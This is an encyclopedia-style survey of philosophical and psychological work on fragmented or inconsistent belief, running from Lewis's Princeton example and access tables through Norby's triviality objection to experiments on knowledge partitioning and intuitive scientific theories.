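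Hoek treats beliefs of this kind as one loosely connected "web of questions" rather than as fragments. The web can include some inconsistent beliefs and need not include everything that follows from them. Stalnaker considered the idea in 1991 and set it aside. He could see how it would work for "people who staff information booths", whose job is to answer questions, but not how it would cover rational action in general. Hoek uses payoffs to try to extend the idea to rational action in general.

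Mandelkern (2026), in the teaching handout *Mind & Language*, illustrates Yalcin's version with Stalnaker's example of a detective who is sure that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. The detective has a settled answer to "Was it the butler or not?" but none to "Was it the butler, the chauffeur or somebody else?" Mandelkern also describes a lottery in which Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets and 550 other people have one each. It seems reasonable to say no when asked whether Susie will win, because she probably won't, but to name her when asked who will win, because nobody else is nearly as likely to. A person may therefore give opposite answers about Susie without having learned anything or gone anywhere. Mandelkern notes that this might just be a mistake about probabilities, in which case the example supports the view less.

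Other philosophers think questions are too narrow a basis for the theory. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal give the example of Chip, whose debit card has a security code. He might be able to pick the code out of a list but not recall it unaided, or he might normally recall it but not when he is stressed or when loud music is playing. The music doesn't change the question the bank asks him. In a later paper, *Idle Questions* (2024), Kipper and colleagues object that Hoek makes the link between belief and action too rigid.

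Their alternative is that someone who believes something has a mental procedure that produces suitable action, quickly enough to be useful, in the circumstances normal for that belief. Chip can then believe that his code is 107 and still fail to produce it while the music is playing. But to apply this to Lewis, we have to decide which circumstances are normal for a belief about Nassau Street, and whether sitting on a train is one of them.

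### How much a single fragment includes

Theories that divide a mind into consistent fragments still imply that each fragment contains too many beliefs. If a fragment is a set of possible worlds, it includes everything that is true in all of them. Bjerring and Tang call the result local omniscience. If a student has two premises and a few simple rules of inference in one fragment, the theory implies that the student already knows everything that follows from them and can act on it, including conclusions that take pages to prove.

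The obvious defence is to divide the student's mind further, so that the premises and the rules are rarely in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that there is no psychological evidence for divisions this fine. The defence would also make people look too stupid, because we could no longer count on someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, to conclude that it has many fountains.

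Question-based theories have a similar difficulty. Kipper and colleagues show that, on these theories, if Chip's answer to "What's the code?" is 107, he must also believe, as a partial answer to the same question, that the code is a prime number, even though he may never have worked that out.

In a related complaint, Schwarz points out that a poor chess player can usually combine two or three facts about a position and act on the result, but misses a checkmate that depends on combining seven or eight. If the facts are all in one fragment, the theory predicts that the player will see the checkmate. If they are in separate fragments, it is hard to explain how the player could combine any of them. Schwarz calls fragmentation a "crude simplification" and thinks a better theory would explain how people retrieve information and convert it into a form they can use.

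### Bringing fragments together

Elga and Rayo model how someone gradually combines what they know. In their example, an associate of Moriarty's offers Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain long sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction because its first part amounts to "it is sunny" and the rest to "it is windy but not sunny", but the wording is too tangled for Watson to see this at a glance.

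Suppose Watson starts with a credence of 0.2 that the sentence is true. The bet has an expected profit of 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15, so he should take it if he has to decide at once. But he can also choose to think. When he attends to one part of the sentence, the obvious logical facts about that part become accessible to him and enter every row of his access table. He then attends to the next part, and the results accumulate. By the end his credence is 0 and the bet has an expected profit of −£5, so he declines it. On this model, the Fragmented Choice Rule also applies to thinking, so he should examine a new part of the sentence if he expects that to help more than the alternatives.

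Egan objects that updating every row is very demanding. Explaining why Watson declines the bet only requires a change to the row he is using at the time. Elga and Rayo call their proposal a toy model and accept in a note that a more general one would probably leave some rows unchanged. Bjerring and Tang argue that local omniscience is a problem for this theory too.

This kind of thinking would not have been enough for Lewis. Each of his pictures of Princeton was already consistent, so more logical reasoning would have changed neither. To combine them, he had to give up some beliefs, and logic alone did not determine which. He kept the belief that both fragments shared and gave up the two compass beliefs.

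Lewis's new direction, northeast-southwest, was in neither fragment. Northeast-southwest and northwest-southeast both lie halfway between east-west and north-south, so compromise alone doesn't explain why he settled on the first. He presumably had further evidence, perhaps a map, although he doesn't mention any. Averaging the rows of his table would not have produced the new belief either. It would have given each of his two original directions a credence of 0.5, the average of 0.95 and 0.05, leaving none for a third.

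Egan calls this process defragmentation and says we have no general theory of how to do it well. Inferring everything from the contradiction would be very bad. Comparing the evidence for the two beliefs and dropping the weaker one seems pretty good, though Lewis ended up dropping both of his.

New evidence does not always bring fragments together. Egan describes Lucille, who cannot recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone suggests Gretl. If every fragment took in every piece of evidence, Lucille would only have to watch the film again to be able to recall the name. It would also be hard to explain how she became divided, since she must have learned the name at some point. Egan therefore thinks that a full description of a divided person has to include what each fragment contains, which behaviour it guides and what evidence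 it responds to. If Lewis saw a map on the train, he might correct the picture he uses there but go on pointing across Nassau Street.

### Why it can be better to stay divided

Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that even a person with unlimited memory and attention can have a reason to keep their beliefs divided. Egan's reason is that people can also be stuck with unreliable ways of forming beliefs, possibly including some of our perceptual systems. If someone can't help forming bad beliefs, it is useful to keep those beliefs separate from the rest.

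Suppose a driver cannot help believing there is water ahead whenever he sees a shimmer on a hot road. If his beliefs were not divided into fragments, he would infer that it had rained, and might cancel a picnic and leave his garden unwatered. If the belief is confined to a fragment that guides only his driving, he slows down for a moment but does nothing else differently. Dividing his beliefs limits both what he infers from this one and what he does because of it.

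Egan compares the divided person with the unified person they would actually be, given how they form beliefs, so the argument does not show that a divided mind is better than a perfect one. For example, when the evidence strongly supports a claim, a person divided between believing it and having no opinion responds to the evidence better than one who consistently denies it.

Egan adds a case in which the troublesome belief may be well supported. A student leaves a philosophy seminar convinced that nothing ever causes anything. She cannot play billiards while acting on that belief, but she does not have to abandon the argument. The philosophical belief can guide what she says in the seminar, while her ordinary beliefs guide her shots.

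Fragmentation works well only when the active fragment suits the situation. Egan notes that a driver in Baltimore can manage without using what he knows about the streets of New Brunswick, but would be in serious difficulty if he could use only that. Keeping a bad belief separate can also protect it from correction. A driver who sees what looks like water on a hot road may know all about mirages, but if the fragment that guides his driving never includes that knowledge, he will keep slowing down for them.

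## Does calling a belief "active" explain an action or only describe it again?

Fragmentation theorists say that Lewis points across Nassau Street because his east-west fragment is active there. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects that this explains nothing. He thinks "active" means only "guiding behaviour", so the theorist is only repeating that Lewis is acting as if the street ran east-west.

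In Norby's variant of Lewis's case, a man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. Sometimes he gives directions that would be correct if his beliefs about compass direction were true, and sometimes directions that would be correct if the streets were parallel. On what Norby calls the classical view, people act as if their beliefs are true. Magellan can't act as if all of his are true, because they are inconsistent. Norby admits that the classical view doesn't explain what Magellan does, but he thinks that fragmentation theories don't explain it either.

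### How the law becomes trivial

A fragmentation theorist might replace the classical view with a more careful law: someone who believes p will be disposed to act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. To use this law, we need to know when a fragment is active. According to Norby, the theory's only answer is that a fragment is active when its beliefs are guiding the person's behaviour. But a person whose behaviour is guided by those beliefs is disposed to act as if they are true. The law then becomes the claim that someone who believes p will be disposed to act as if p is true whenever they are disposed to act as if p, and everything else in the fragment, is true. This claim is trivially true, so we can't use it to predict what anyone will do.

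Even if this argument is right, beliefs can still explain actions. Lewis's belief that the street runs east-west, together with his wish to answer honestly, explains why he pointed across it and not along it. This explanation could be wrong, since he might just have copied the person next to him. But if "active" only means "guiding", calling the belief active doesn't explain why he used it instead of the conflicting belief he would have used on the train.

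The theorist could make the law informative by stating the conditions in which people use a belief, such as being on Nassau Street. Norby does not object to such generalisations, but he thinks they make the fragments unnecessary. If we know that Lewis relies on the east-west belief whenever he is on the street, we can predict how he will point without mentioning a fragment.

Norby does not think the word "activation" is empty when cognitive scientists use it, because they try to discover what activates a piece of knowledge, and their results could have been different. But he doubts that fragmentation theorists can borrow this notion. People often don't use activated knowledge in what they do next, so the law would be false instead of trivial. A weaker law, that people are more likely to use a belief once something has activated it, could still be both informative and true, and Norby's argument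 doesn't rule it out.

### Belief and acceptance

The theorist might instead claim only that someone who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is equally true of states that are not beliefs. His main example is acceptance, Stalnaker's term for treating something as true for a limited purpose, whether or not one believes it.

Suppose a woman tells a friend that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. The friend knows the tooth isn't gold, but he wants to hear about the hat, so he doesn't correct her and talks as if it were. During that conversation he acts as if the tooth is gold, which is all the modest claim requires for him to count as believing it. Norby says that pretending and assuming something for the sake of argument are equally good examples. The classical view can deny that the friend believes the tooth is gold, because on that view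 a believer would act as if it were in a wide range of circumstances.

The theorist could reply that, in some circumstances, a believer acts as if p is true whatever they want. If offered the chance during the same conversation, the friend would refuse to bet that the tooth was gold, whereas Lewis, on the train, would bet that the tracks ran north-south. This separates Lewis from the friend, but it does not work for Ron, who plays chess well while giving bad advice. Even at the board, his sound beliefs about chess guide him only when he wants to make a move, not when he wants to help a classmate.

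Elga and Rayo take another approach, rejecting the principle that a person believes whatever is accessible to them in at least one elicitation condition. As a rule of thumb, they would credit someone with a belief only if the person's access table predicts enough of the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with it. The friend has very few of the dispositions of someone who thinks the tooth is gold, so this rule seems to avoid Norby's objection. But it makes belief a matter of degree, and a fragment that guides very little of what a person does may no longer contain beliefs.

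Norby considers adding a condition about causes. Lewis presumably formed his beliefs about Princeton in response to evidence, whereas the friend went along with the gold tooth for convenience. Norby grants that this might distinguish belief from acceptance, but he thinks it would miss the point, because the two also seem to play different roles in what people think and do.

### Memory cues

Norby also doubts that fragments match any division of the mind that psychologists recognise. How easily people retrieve a memory depends on how recently and how often they have retrieved it, and on whether something around them acts as a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". Two memories usually have different cues, even if they belong to the same memory system.

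Norby's example starts from the widely accepted view that separate systems handle knowledge about living things and knowledge about objects such as tools. Suppose someone believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind this person of what they believe about octopuses without bringing spiders to mind, so they never notice the inconsistency. A fragmentation theorist would have to put some of these beliefs in different fragments, although they all concern living things and may belong to one system.

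According to Norby, networks of associated memories don't match fragments either. The links in such a network can be temporary, depend on context, and be stronger in one direction than the other.

This is good evidence that fragments are not the large memory systems that psychologists have identified. It does not rule out smaller groupings or count against a theorist who uses fragments only as a model of behaviour. Norby recognises this, so he relies mainly on the argument that the model is trivial.

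### Why an access table needs broad conditions

Elga and Rayo reply to Norby that an access table explains a person's action by showing that the action fits a pattern. This is why they rule out very narrow elicitation conditions.

To see why this matters, imagine a man who tosses a coin whenever someone asks him for north. If it lands heads, he points across the street or the tracks, and if it lands tails, he points along them. We could still give him an access table with one row for each action:

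| Elicitation condition | What he does | Picture we enter in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on the street on Monday at 9:00 | Points across the street | Both run east-west |
| Asked on the street on Monday at 9:10 | Points along the street | Both run north-south |
| Asked on the train on Monday at 17:00 | Points across the tracks | Both run east-west |
| Asked on the train on Monday at 17:10 | Points along the tracks | Both run north-south |

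If each row gives a credence of 0.95 to the picture we entered, each of his actions has the highest expected utility, but only because we filled in the rows after seeing what he did. Over ten occasions he could point in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and we could fill in a ten-row table to fit any of them. We also couldn't use the table to predict where he will point on the eleventh occasion.

Suppose people ask Lewis which way is north five times on the street and five times on the train, and his table has only one row for each place. This table can fit only 2 × 2 = 4 of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers. After seeing him point once in each place, we can predict the other eight answers, and any of those predictions could be wrong.

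Attributing a belief to Lewis is useful because it predicts more than where he points. We don't need beliefs to predict his pointing, since "He points across the street and along the tracks" is just as short and fits the same sequences. But if one row covers every choice he makes on the street that depends on which way the street runs, we can also work out where he will mark north on a sketch, which pavement he will choose if he wants shade, and which way he will point if he wants to mislead someone. If he then marks north somewhere we didn't predict, we may be tempted to give sketching its own row, but each row we add this way makes the table predict less, even though it fits better.

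Elga and Rayo give no formula for how broad the conditions should be, so two theorists could reasonably disagree about whether sketching should have its own row.

Even a good table leaves out how information becomes accessible. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who can't say at what angle a slot is cut or turn a card to match it. When asked to put the card into the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. Two rows describe her successes and failures and would lead us to expect the same pattern at untried angles, but they don't explain why she can use the information for one action and not the other. Similarly, Lewis's table shows that he uses the east-west picture because he is on the street. That is informative, but we might still want to know how being on the street leads him to use that picture.

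### Limits on interpretation

Interpretationists hold that what people believe depends on which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of them overall. Egan sees this as one way to stop fragmentation from becoming trivial, because some ways a person could behave should rule out explaining their behaviour by beliefs and desires. The man with the coin is a plausible example. To interpret him as acting on beliefs about the street, we would have to say that he changes fragments every few minutes for no reason.

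A good interpretation also has to fit a person's evidence. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston, 2022) gives a version of Lewis's case in which Andy, when he is on foot, thinks that Charing Cross Road in London runs east-west. When he is on the train, he thinks it runs north-south, because the train takes a misleading turn. The turn gives us a reason to credit him with that second belief apart from anything he does on the train. We have no similar reason to credit the man with the coin with the beliefs we invented for him.

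These constraints limit which fragments we can attribute to a person, but they do less to determine when the person uses each one. Egan imagines a counterpart to Lewis who has the same two pictures of Princeton but uses each one where Lewis uses the other. If both men have seen the same evidence, and each acts sensibly given the picture he is using, an interpreter would have to watch what they do to tell them apart.

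Interpretationists also need to decide whether there is a fact about which access table correctly describes a person. Elga and Rayo mention a realist approach, on which exactly one table does, and a modelling approach, on which theorists choose whichever table is most fruitful. On the modelling approach, calling a fragment active can help us organise and predict Lewis's behaviour, but it does not identify a state in him that made him point.

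### Fragments as separate stores

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) treat fragments as real parts of how people store information. Their theory has five theses.

| Thesis | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Isolation | People store information in distinct data structures, or fragments, which they can access independently |
| Inconsistency | A belief and its negation prompt revision if they are in the same fragment, but need not if they are in different ones |
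| Locality | People normally update one fragment at a time |
| Redundancy | People may have copies of the same belief in several fragments |
| Multiple Resistance | The beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change |

The theory makes three predictions. People will very often store inconsistent information. Changes in their surroundings that are irrelevant to a task will affect which information they use for it. And they will find it hardest to give up the beliefs they identify with, such as the belief that they are good or clever.

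Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast this with the idea that people have a single web of belief, which they keep consistent and update as a whole. If that idea were right, new information would remove any beliefs that conflicted with it, and irrelevant changes of setting would usually make no difference. People would also be most reluctant to give up beliefs about logic and mathematics, because doing so would force them to revise the most other beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the experimental evidence favours fragments, though they say they have not proved their theory and suspect the truth lies somewhere in between.

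The theory offers an answer to Norby's claim that fragments are unnecessary once we know the conditions in which people use each belief. If Lewis stores several beliefs together, they should become available together, and he should revise them together. A list of the cues for each belief would not lead us to expect this. Locality would also explain why a map Lewis sees on the train might not change how he points on the street. Norby's point about memory cues is still a threat, because if every belief responded to its own cues and none came in groups, there would be no reason to talk about fragments.

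### Finding the active belief before the action

To answer Norby's argument, a theorist needs a test that identifies the active belief before the action, or at least without relying on the action it is supposed to explain. The test must also be able to count against the theory. If it picks out Lewis's east-west belief and he then honestly points along the street, the theorist can't decide that the north-south fragment was active after all.

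Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose principles that could provide such a test, though they call them speculative. They suggest that fragments have headings, usually for the place where the person learned the information, and that people search the headings before the contents. In their example, someone learns the word "pusillanimous" on a first visit to a café, Bar Bert. That person stores the word in a new Bar Bert fragment and will later recall its meaning faster after a reminder of the café. If a friend at another café, Cafe Cat, passes on news about Bar Bert, the news goes into the Cafe Cat fragment. A later mention of Bar Bert will tend to open the Bar Bert fragment, even if the Cafe Cat fragment contains more information about Bar Bert.

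They also describe someone who is looking at birds and wonders when warblers pass through New York. The person first searches the fragment already active because of where they are, then looks for one headed "warbler", then one headed by something else they have noticed, such as a tree. If these searches fail, they fall back on the largest fragment. Recently used fragments are also easier to reactivate. An observer could in principle know the person's location, history and recent thoughts before the person answers.

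These principles suggest that Lewis will use what he learned on Nassau Street when he is there, and what he learned on the train when he is travelling. Their prediction is less definite if someone on the train asks him which way Nassau Street runs. The question might lead him to a fragment headed "Nassau Street", and he would answer east-west. But he might first search the fragment he is using on the train, infer from it that the street runs parallel to the tracks, and answer north-south. His answer could count against the theory only if the theory specified more about when a search stops.

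Ron is a harder case. Egan suggests that Bendaña and Mandelbaum's proposal may have trouble with people who use two fragments at the same time. Under their principle of Merge, a person whose active fragments contain inconsistent information makes them consistent and combines them. If Ron's good play and bad advice come from fragments that are both active all evening, his advice should improve or his play should get worse. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that he switches rapidly between fragments, but they would then need evidence of the switching other than his moves and remarks.

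Merge makes sense only if a fragment is not defined as whatever a person uses together. Johnston points out that if we define fragments by access, beliefs used in the same episode of reasoning automatically belong to the same fragment, so it is trivially true that nobody reasons from two fragments at once. If a fragment is instead a consistent body of belief, this is a substantial claim, and Johnston thinks it is false. She argues that people sometimes reason with two bodies of belief that are inconsistent with each other, and that doing so can be rational.

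Even a successful test for an active fragment might not identify the belief that guided an action. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, someone ordering coffee in Bar Bert has a belief about what "pusillanimous" means available, but that belief plays no part in the order. An active belief, in this sense, is available for use, but the person may not use it. "Active" therefore means something different from "guided the action", but we still have to find out which of the available beliefs led to the action.

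More specific theories are also more likely to be wrong. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez describes this as a dilemma for belief fragments and for mental files, which are collections of information that a person typically treats as being about one thing. The worry is that each notion either explains very little or conflicts with the evidence. Murez tries to answer the dilemma and defends a model of belief that includes both fragments and files.

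### Separate stores or limited processing

People might also fail to use information because they haven't processed it, rather than because it is in another fragment. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops this alternative from an example of Stalnaker's. A machine receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, both components register "odd". That is enough to determine that the sum is even, but the machine has no single output for even sums. If an engineer adds a component C that gives one output when A and B agree and another when they differ, the machine can respond to whether the sum is even.

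The paper defines a system as having access to information, in a given condition and for a given purpose, if it is disposed to make the relevant behaviour depend on that information. Norby's objection would apply if we said that the machine responded to the even sum because it had access to that sum. But the wiring explains the response better. An engineer can check whether component C is there before anyone enters a number.

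A system can have this kind of limited access to information without having fragments. Component A registers whether the first number is even. But with component C in place, the machine gives the same output for two odd numbers as for two even ones, so its behaviour can never depend on whether the first number is even. A fragmentation theory would require this information to guide the machine in some possible circumstances, but no such circumstances exist.

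The paper applies the same idea to Lewis, building on Bjerring and Tang's objection that fragments contain too many beliefs. If Lewis's east-west fragment includes everything that follows from it, he should be disposed, in some situation, to deny that the railroad runs north-south. But he may never have worked this out. He could hold all three of his original beliefs in a single body of belief without having spent the time or attention needed to combine them. He would point across the street because the question and the street in front of him bring his belief about the street to mind, without any change of fragment.

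This is a simpler explanation of Lewis's behaviour, but it works less well for Elga and Rayo's witness, who picks out bearded men from lineups but describes a beardless man to the sketch artist. Her two beliefs give opposite answers to the same question about the same man. Lack of time might explain why she hasn't compared them, but it doesn't explain why she uses one in the lineup and the other with the artist.

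It may also be hard to tell the two explanations apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases but being able to access only one at a time, and having one database but being able to access only half of it. They admit they have no idea how to find out whether someone failed to use information because they searched for it badly or stored it badly.

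## What do experiments show about how one of two conflicting beliefs comes to control behaviour?

Psychologists can study what happens to the belief that a person doesn't act on, though they can't directly observe whether the contents of memory are divided. On a selection account, something about the situation determines which belief guides the response, and the other has no effect. When Lewis points across Nassau Street, for example, his north-south picture of Princeton may have no influence on where he points. On a competition account, both beliefs push him towards a response, and the stronger one determines what he does. On a mixture account, both influence the response, which falls somewhere between those that each belief would produce alone.

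If selection is right, Lewis should point across the street as quickly and reliably as someone who never held the other belief. If his beliefs compete, he should still usually point across the street, but he may take longer and sometimes point along it. If they mix, he should point diagonally. Many experiments can't detect a mixture because they allow only two answers, as when a child has to put a card in one of two trays. Averages can also mislead. If half of a group point across a street and half along it, the average direction is diagonal, although nobody pointed that way.

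### Fires, curves and bells

The best-known evidence for selection comes from *Knowledge partitioning* (Lewandowsky and Kirsner, 2000). In its two experiments, experienced firefighters predicted how Australian bush fires would spread. Fires tend to travel with the wind and uphill, so they are harder to predict when the wind blows downhill. The firefighters were usually accurate, but some of their predictions depended on a description that made no physical difference. When they read that crews had to bring a fire under control, they mostly expected it to travel with the wind. But when they read that an identical fire was a back burn, which crews light to use up the fuel in front of an advancing fire, they mostly expected it to travel uphill, into the wind.

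The two beliefs can't both be true of the same fire, but the firefighters may have learned each one from cases in which it was accurate. For example, if crews prefer to light back burns in light winds, the slope will usually matter more to a back burn than to a fire that is out of control. The mistake would then show up only when an experimenter kept the wind the same and changed what the fire was called.

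This looks like selection, but a competition account also predicts it. The words "back burn" might strengthen the belief about slopes without suppressing the belief about wind. To tell the accounts apart, we would need to know whether the firefighters' beliefs about wind still affected their predictions about back burns.

Later experiments on what Lewandowsky calls knowledge partitioning come closer to answering this. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002), in *Simplified learning in complex situations*, taught people how one quantity depends on another. In some of the experiments the relationship was a curve, and a label marked which half of the curve people were looking at. They didn't need the label, since the second quantity could be worked out from the first alone.

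Suppose the curve rises until the first quantity reaches 10 and then falls, and that values up to 10 usually come with label A and higher values with label B. A person can simplify the task by learning a rising line for A and a falling line for B. Someone who has done this will predict a higher result at 15 than at 10 if the 15 comes with label A, and a lower result if it comes with label B. Someone who blended the two lines would give an answer in between with either label.

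Lewandowsky and his colleagues found that people's predictions depended on the label. People answered with a quantity, so they could have given an intermediate answer. This makes the result better evidence against an even mixture than a choice between two options would be. People also divided a simple downward-sloping line in this way, but not an upward-sloping one, which is easier to learn. This suggests that people split what they know when it helps them cope with a difficult task.

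*Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* extended the idea to sorting things into categories, in four experiments. A context cue marked the parts of a complicated boundary between categories, and many participants learned the parts separately and used each one only in its own context. The paper describes earlier findings that people can use one "parcel" of knowledge without regard to what they demonstrably know in another. If that is right, the unused knowledge has no effect on behaviour, as the selection account requires. But only some participants divided their knowledge, so people can differ in this way even on the same task.

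Animals' responses can also depend on context. Bendaña and Mandelbaum give the example of a dog that learns in one place that a bell comes before food. In a second place, a trainer repeatedly rings the bell without giving food, and the dog eventually stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first place, it salivates at the bell again. Psychologists call this renewal, and they have found it in people and in almost every type of conditioning they have tested for it. It can happen after as many as 160 trials without the expected outcome. A response can also return just because time has passed.

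Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the dog stores a copy of the association tied to the first place, and that training elsewhere doesn't change it. They give the same explanation for why attempts to reduce people's implicit biases, such as automatic associations between an ethnic group and a trait, often work at first but wear off by a second test. The training changes only the fragment active at the time, and the second test may activate another.

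Renewal is weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs than the firefighters' predictions are, because a dog that had learned "the bell means food here but not there" would behave in the same way, and that belief is consistent. Lewis thought that the same street ran in two directions, whereas food really did follow the bell in one place and not in the other. Renewal also doesn't show that the unused association is inactive. In the place where no food followed the bell, the dog may still associate the bell with food while something it learned later competes with that association and holds the response back.

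### Scientific facts that seem false

If two beliefs compete, the losing belief might slow people down even when they answer correctly. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, looked for this delay by asking 65 American college students to judge whether 200 short statements about nature were true or false. Half of the statements were either true on both a young child's theory and the scientific one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", or false on both. The rest, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", were true on one theory and false on the other.

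The statements came in matched sets with similar wording, spread over ten subjects. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Subject | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Average time when they agree | Average time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.53 s | 4.13 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 3.25 s | 3.65 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.46 s | 3.70 s |
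| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.15 s |

Students were less accurate in all ten subjects when the childhood and scientific theories conflicted. They were also slower in all ten, although two of the differences in speed were not statistically significant. When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, nine of the ten differences in speed were significant. A student who answers correctly has presumably used the scientific belief, so the delay suggests that the childhood belief was still present and active.

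When the theories conflicted, students did no better than chance on evolution and mechanics. Some may never have learned the science, in which case they had one mistaken belief rather than two conflicting ones. Shtulman and Valcarcel's figures don't reliably support their argument that students felt more conflict in subjects that people usually master later. They report a longer delay for those subjects, at 507 milliseconds against 375 for the earlier ones, but their figures for the separate subjects average about 300 milliseconds for the later subjects and 376 for the earlier ones.

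The basic result has held up well. Shtulman and Valcarcel's full paper, published in 2012, used 150 students and the same number of statements, as Scientific American reported. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) tested 104 younger adults (average age about 20) and 48 older adults (average age about 65), and concluded that the early theories persist for more than four decades after people learn the science. Even science professors were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted, although most of the questions were outside their own fields.

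A defender of selection could reply that people may use only one belief in the end, but take longer to select it when there are two to choose from. If so, helping them select the scientific belief should make them faster as well as more accurate. Shtulman and Young (2024) tried two ways of doing this in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*.

In their first study, 100 students judged whether 480 statements were true. Some statements were counterintuitive, such as "air occupies space", and others were intuitive, such as "bricks occupy space". Between statements, one group saw scientific pictures, such as a diagram of the forces on an object, another saw everyday pictures, such as dumbbells, and a third saw only a cross. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high in the group that saw scientific pictures as in either of the others, but that group answered no faster.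 Across all three groups, correct answers took an average of 1,064 milliseconds for counterintuitive statements and 940 milliseconds for intuitive ones.

Shtulman and Young found no sign that the pictures helped more with counterintuitive statements than with intuitive ones, where there was no conflict to resolve. The pictures may therefore have just made students more careful, without strengthening their scientific beliefs. Shtulman and Young doubt this, partly because students were no less accurate with everyday pictures than with no pictures.

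Their second study gives clearer evidence. They tested 138 students before and after a seven-minute lesson on either living things or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject they studied rose from 81% to 92%. The gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 in that subject, but did not shrink in the other. Students also answered faster, but they sped up about as much in the subject they had not studied, so this was probably due to practice. Young and Shtulman had already found the same pattern in primary-school children, who became more accurate but no faster after a shorter lesson.

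Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people to favour the scientific answer without preventing the intuitive one from coming to mind. This supports the view that the two beliefs compete, but the delay may have another cause. People generally take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, although nobody needs to suppress a belief that penguins aren't birds. Air may similarly be an unusual example of matter, so a single belief about matter might take longer to apply to air than to bricks.

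Other evidence makes this explanation less attractive. In brain scans, areas associated with detecting errors and inhibiting responses were more active when people answered counterintuitive questions correctly. People with Alzheimer's disease, who often lose some ability to inhibit responses, tend to fall back on intuitive theories even when they have plenty of time. If air were only an unusual example, weaker inhibition would not obviously lead people to give the childish answer. But Alzheimer's also damages memory, so these patients may have forgotten some of the science.

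The delay is an average over thousands of answers. In Shtulman and Young's first study, it was about an eighth of a second, while the standard deviation of the response times was more than a second. A student who takes a long time to agree that air has weight may have overcome a contrary belief or may have been distracted. The study therefore shows that early beliefs often interfere, but not whether one interfered with a particular answer.

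### Contradictory beliefs at the same moment

In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, Sloman (1996) argued that people have two competing systems of reasoning, one that works by similarity and association and one that follows rules. His main evidence was that some problems lead people to believe two contradictory answers at once.

One of his examples is Kahneman and Tversky's problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

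P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

Sloman was interested in people who know and accept that a woman cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. When a description of her fits a feminist well, they still feel drawn to the wrong answer, that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Similarly, two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them to be the same length.

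If Sloman is right, both beliefs are active when a person answers the question about Linda correctly, because the person is aware of the wrong answer and resists it. By contrast, Lewis on Nassau Street was not tempted to give the answer he would have given on the train.

Sloman's conclusion depends on what he means by "belief". He counts any inclination or feeling that an answer is right, even if it is too weak to act on. In this sense, someone can believe that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller while being certain that she isn't. On a stricter definition, the person has one belief and a persistent temptation to make a mistake. A feeling of conflict also doesn't show that both answers were in the person's mind at the same instant. Rowbottom, who thinks that degrees of belief can fluctuate quickly, could say that the person alternates between them.

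### Children who say one thing and do another

In the cases so far, the conflict is between two answers to similar questions. Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) reported an apparent conflict between what young children say and what they do.

In one task, a child sorts cards into two trays, each marked with a picture. Suppose one tray shows a blue truck and the other a red flower, and the child has to sort a red truck. It belongs with the blue truck in the shape game and with the red flower in the colour game. Three-year-olds easily learn whichever game comes first, but when the experimenter announces the other game, most of them keep using the old rule. If the experimenter asks where red things go in the colour game, many of these children point to the correct tray and then put the next red truck in the wrong one.

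Researchers in the United States, Canada, England, Scotland and Austria have found that three-year-olds keep to the old rule. *Age-related Asynchrony of Knowledge and Action* (1991) had earlier found a similar gap between what children knew and how they sorted. It also gave evidence that greater demands on memory were not the only reason the sorting task was harder.

One interpretation is that a child has two beliefs about where the red truck goes, and that the new one guides speech while the old one guides the hand. The child would then be like Ron, who plays chess well but gives bad advice. This would also count as selection, because the type of response would determine which belief the child used.

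Some later results don't fit this well. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) note that many three-year-olds keep sorting wrongly even after someone tells them they have made a mistake. They also describe an experiment in which three-year-olds told a puppet it was wrong when it switched to the new rule and right when it kept to the old one. The children made this error in speech, without handling the cards themselves, so it can't have been only a habit of hand movement.

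Munakata and Yerys (2001) noticed that the usual question, "Where do red things go in the colour game?", was easier than the sorting. The question mentions only a colour, so nothing in it reminds the child of the old rule, whereas a red truck matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. Munakata and Yerys therefore asked "Where does the red truck go in the colour game?", which mentions both. According to Rennie, Bull and Diamond, the children now made mistakes in their answers as well as in their sorting. The gap between knowledge and action disappeared once the question was as hard as the sorting.

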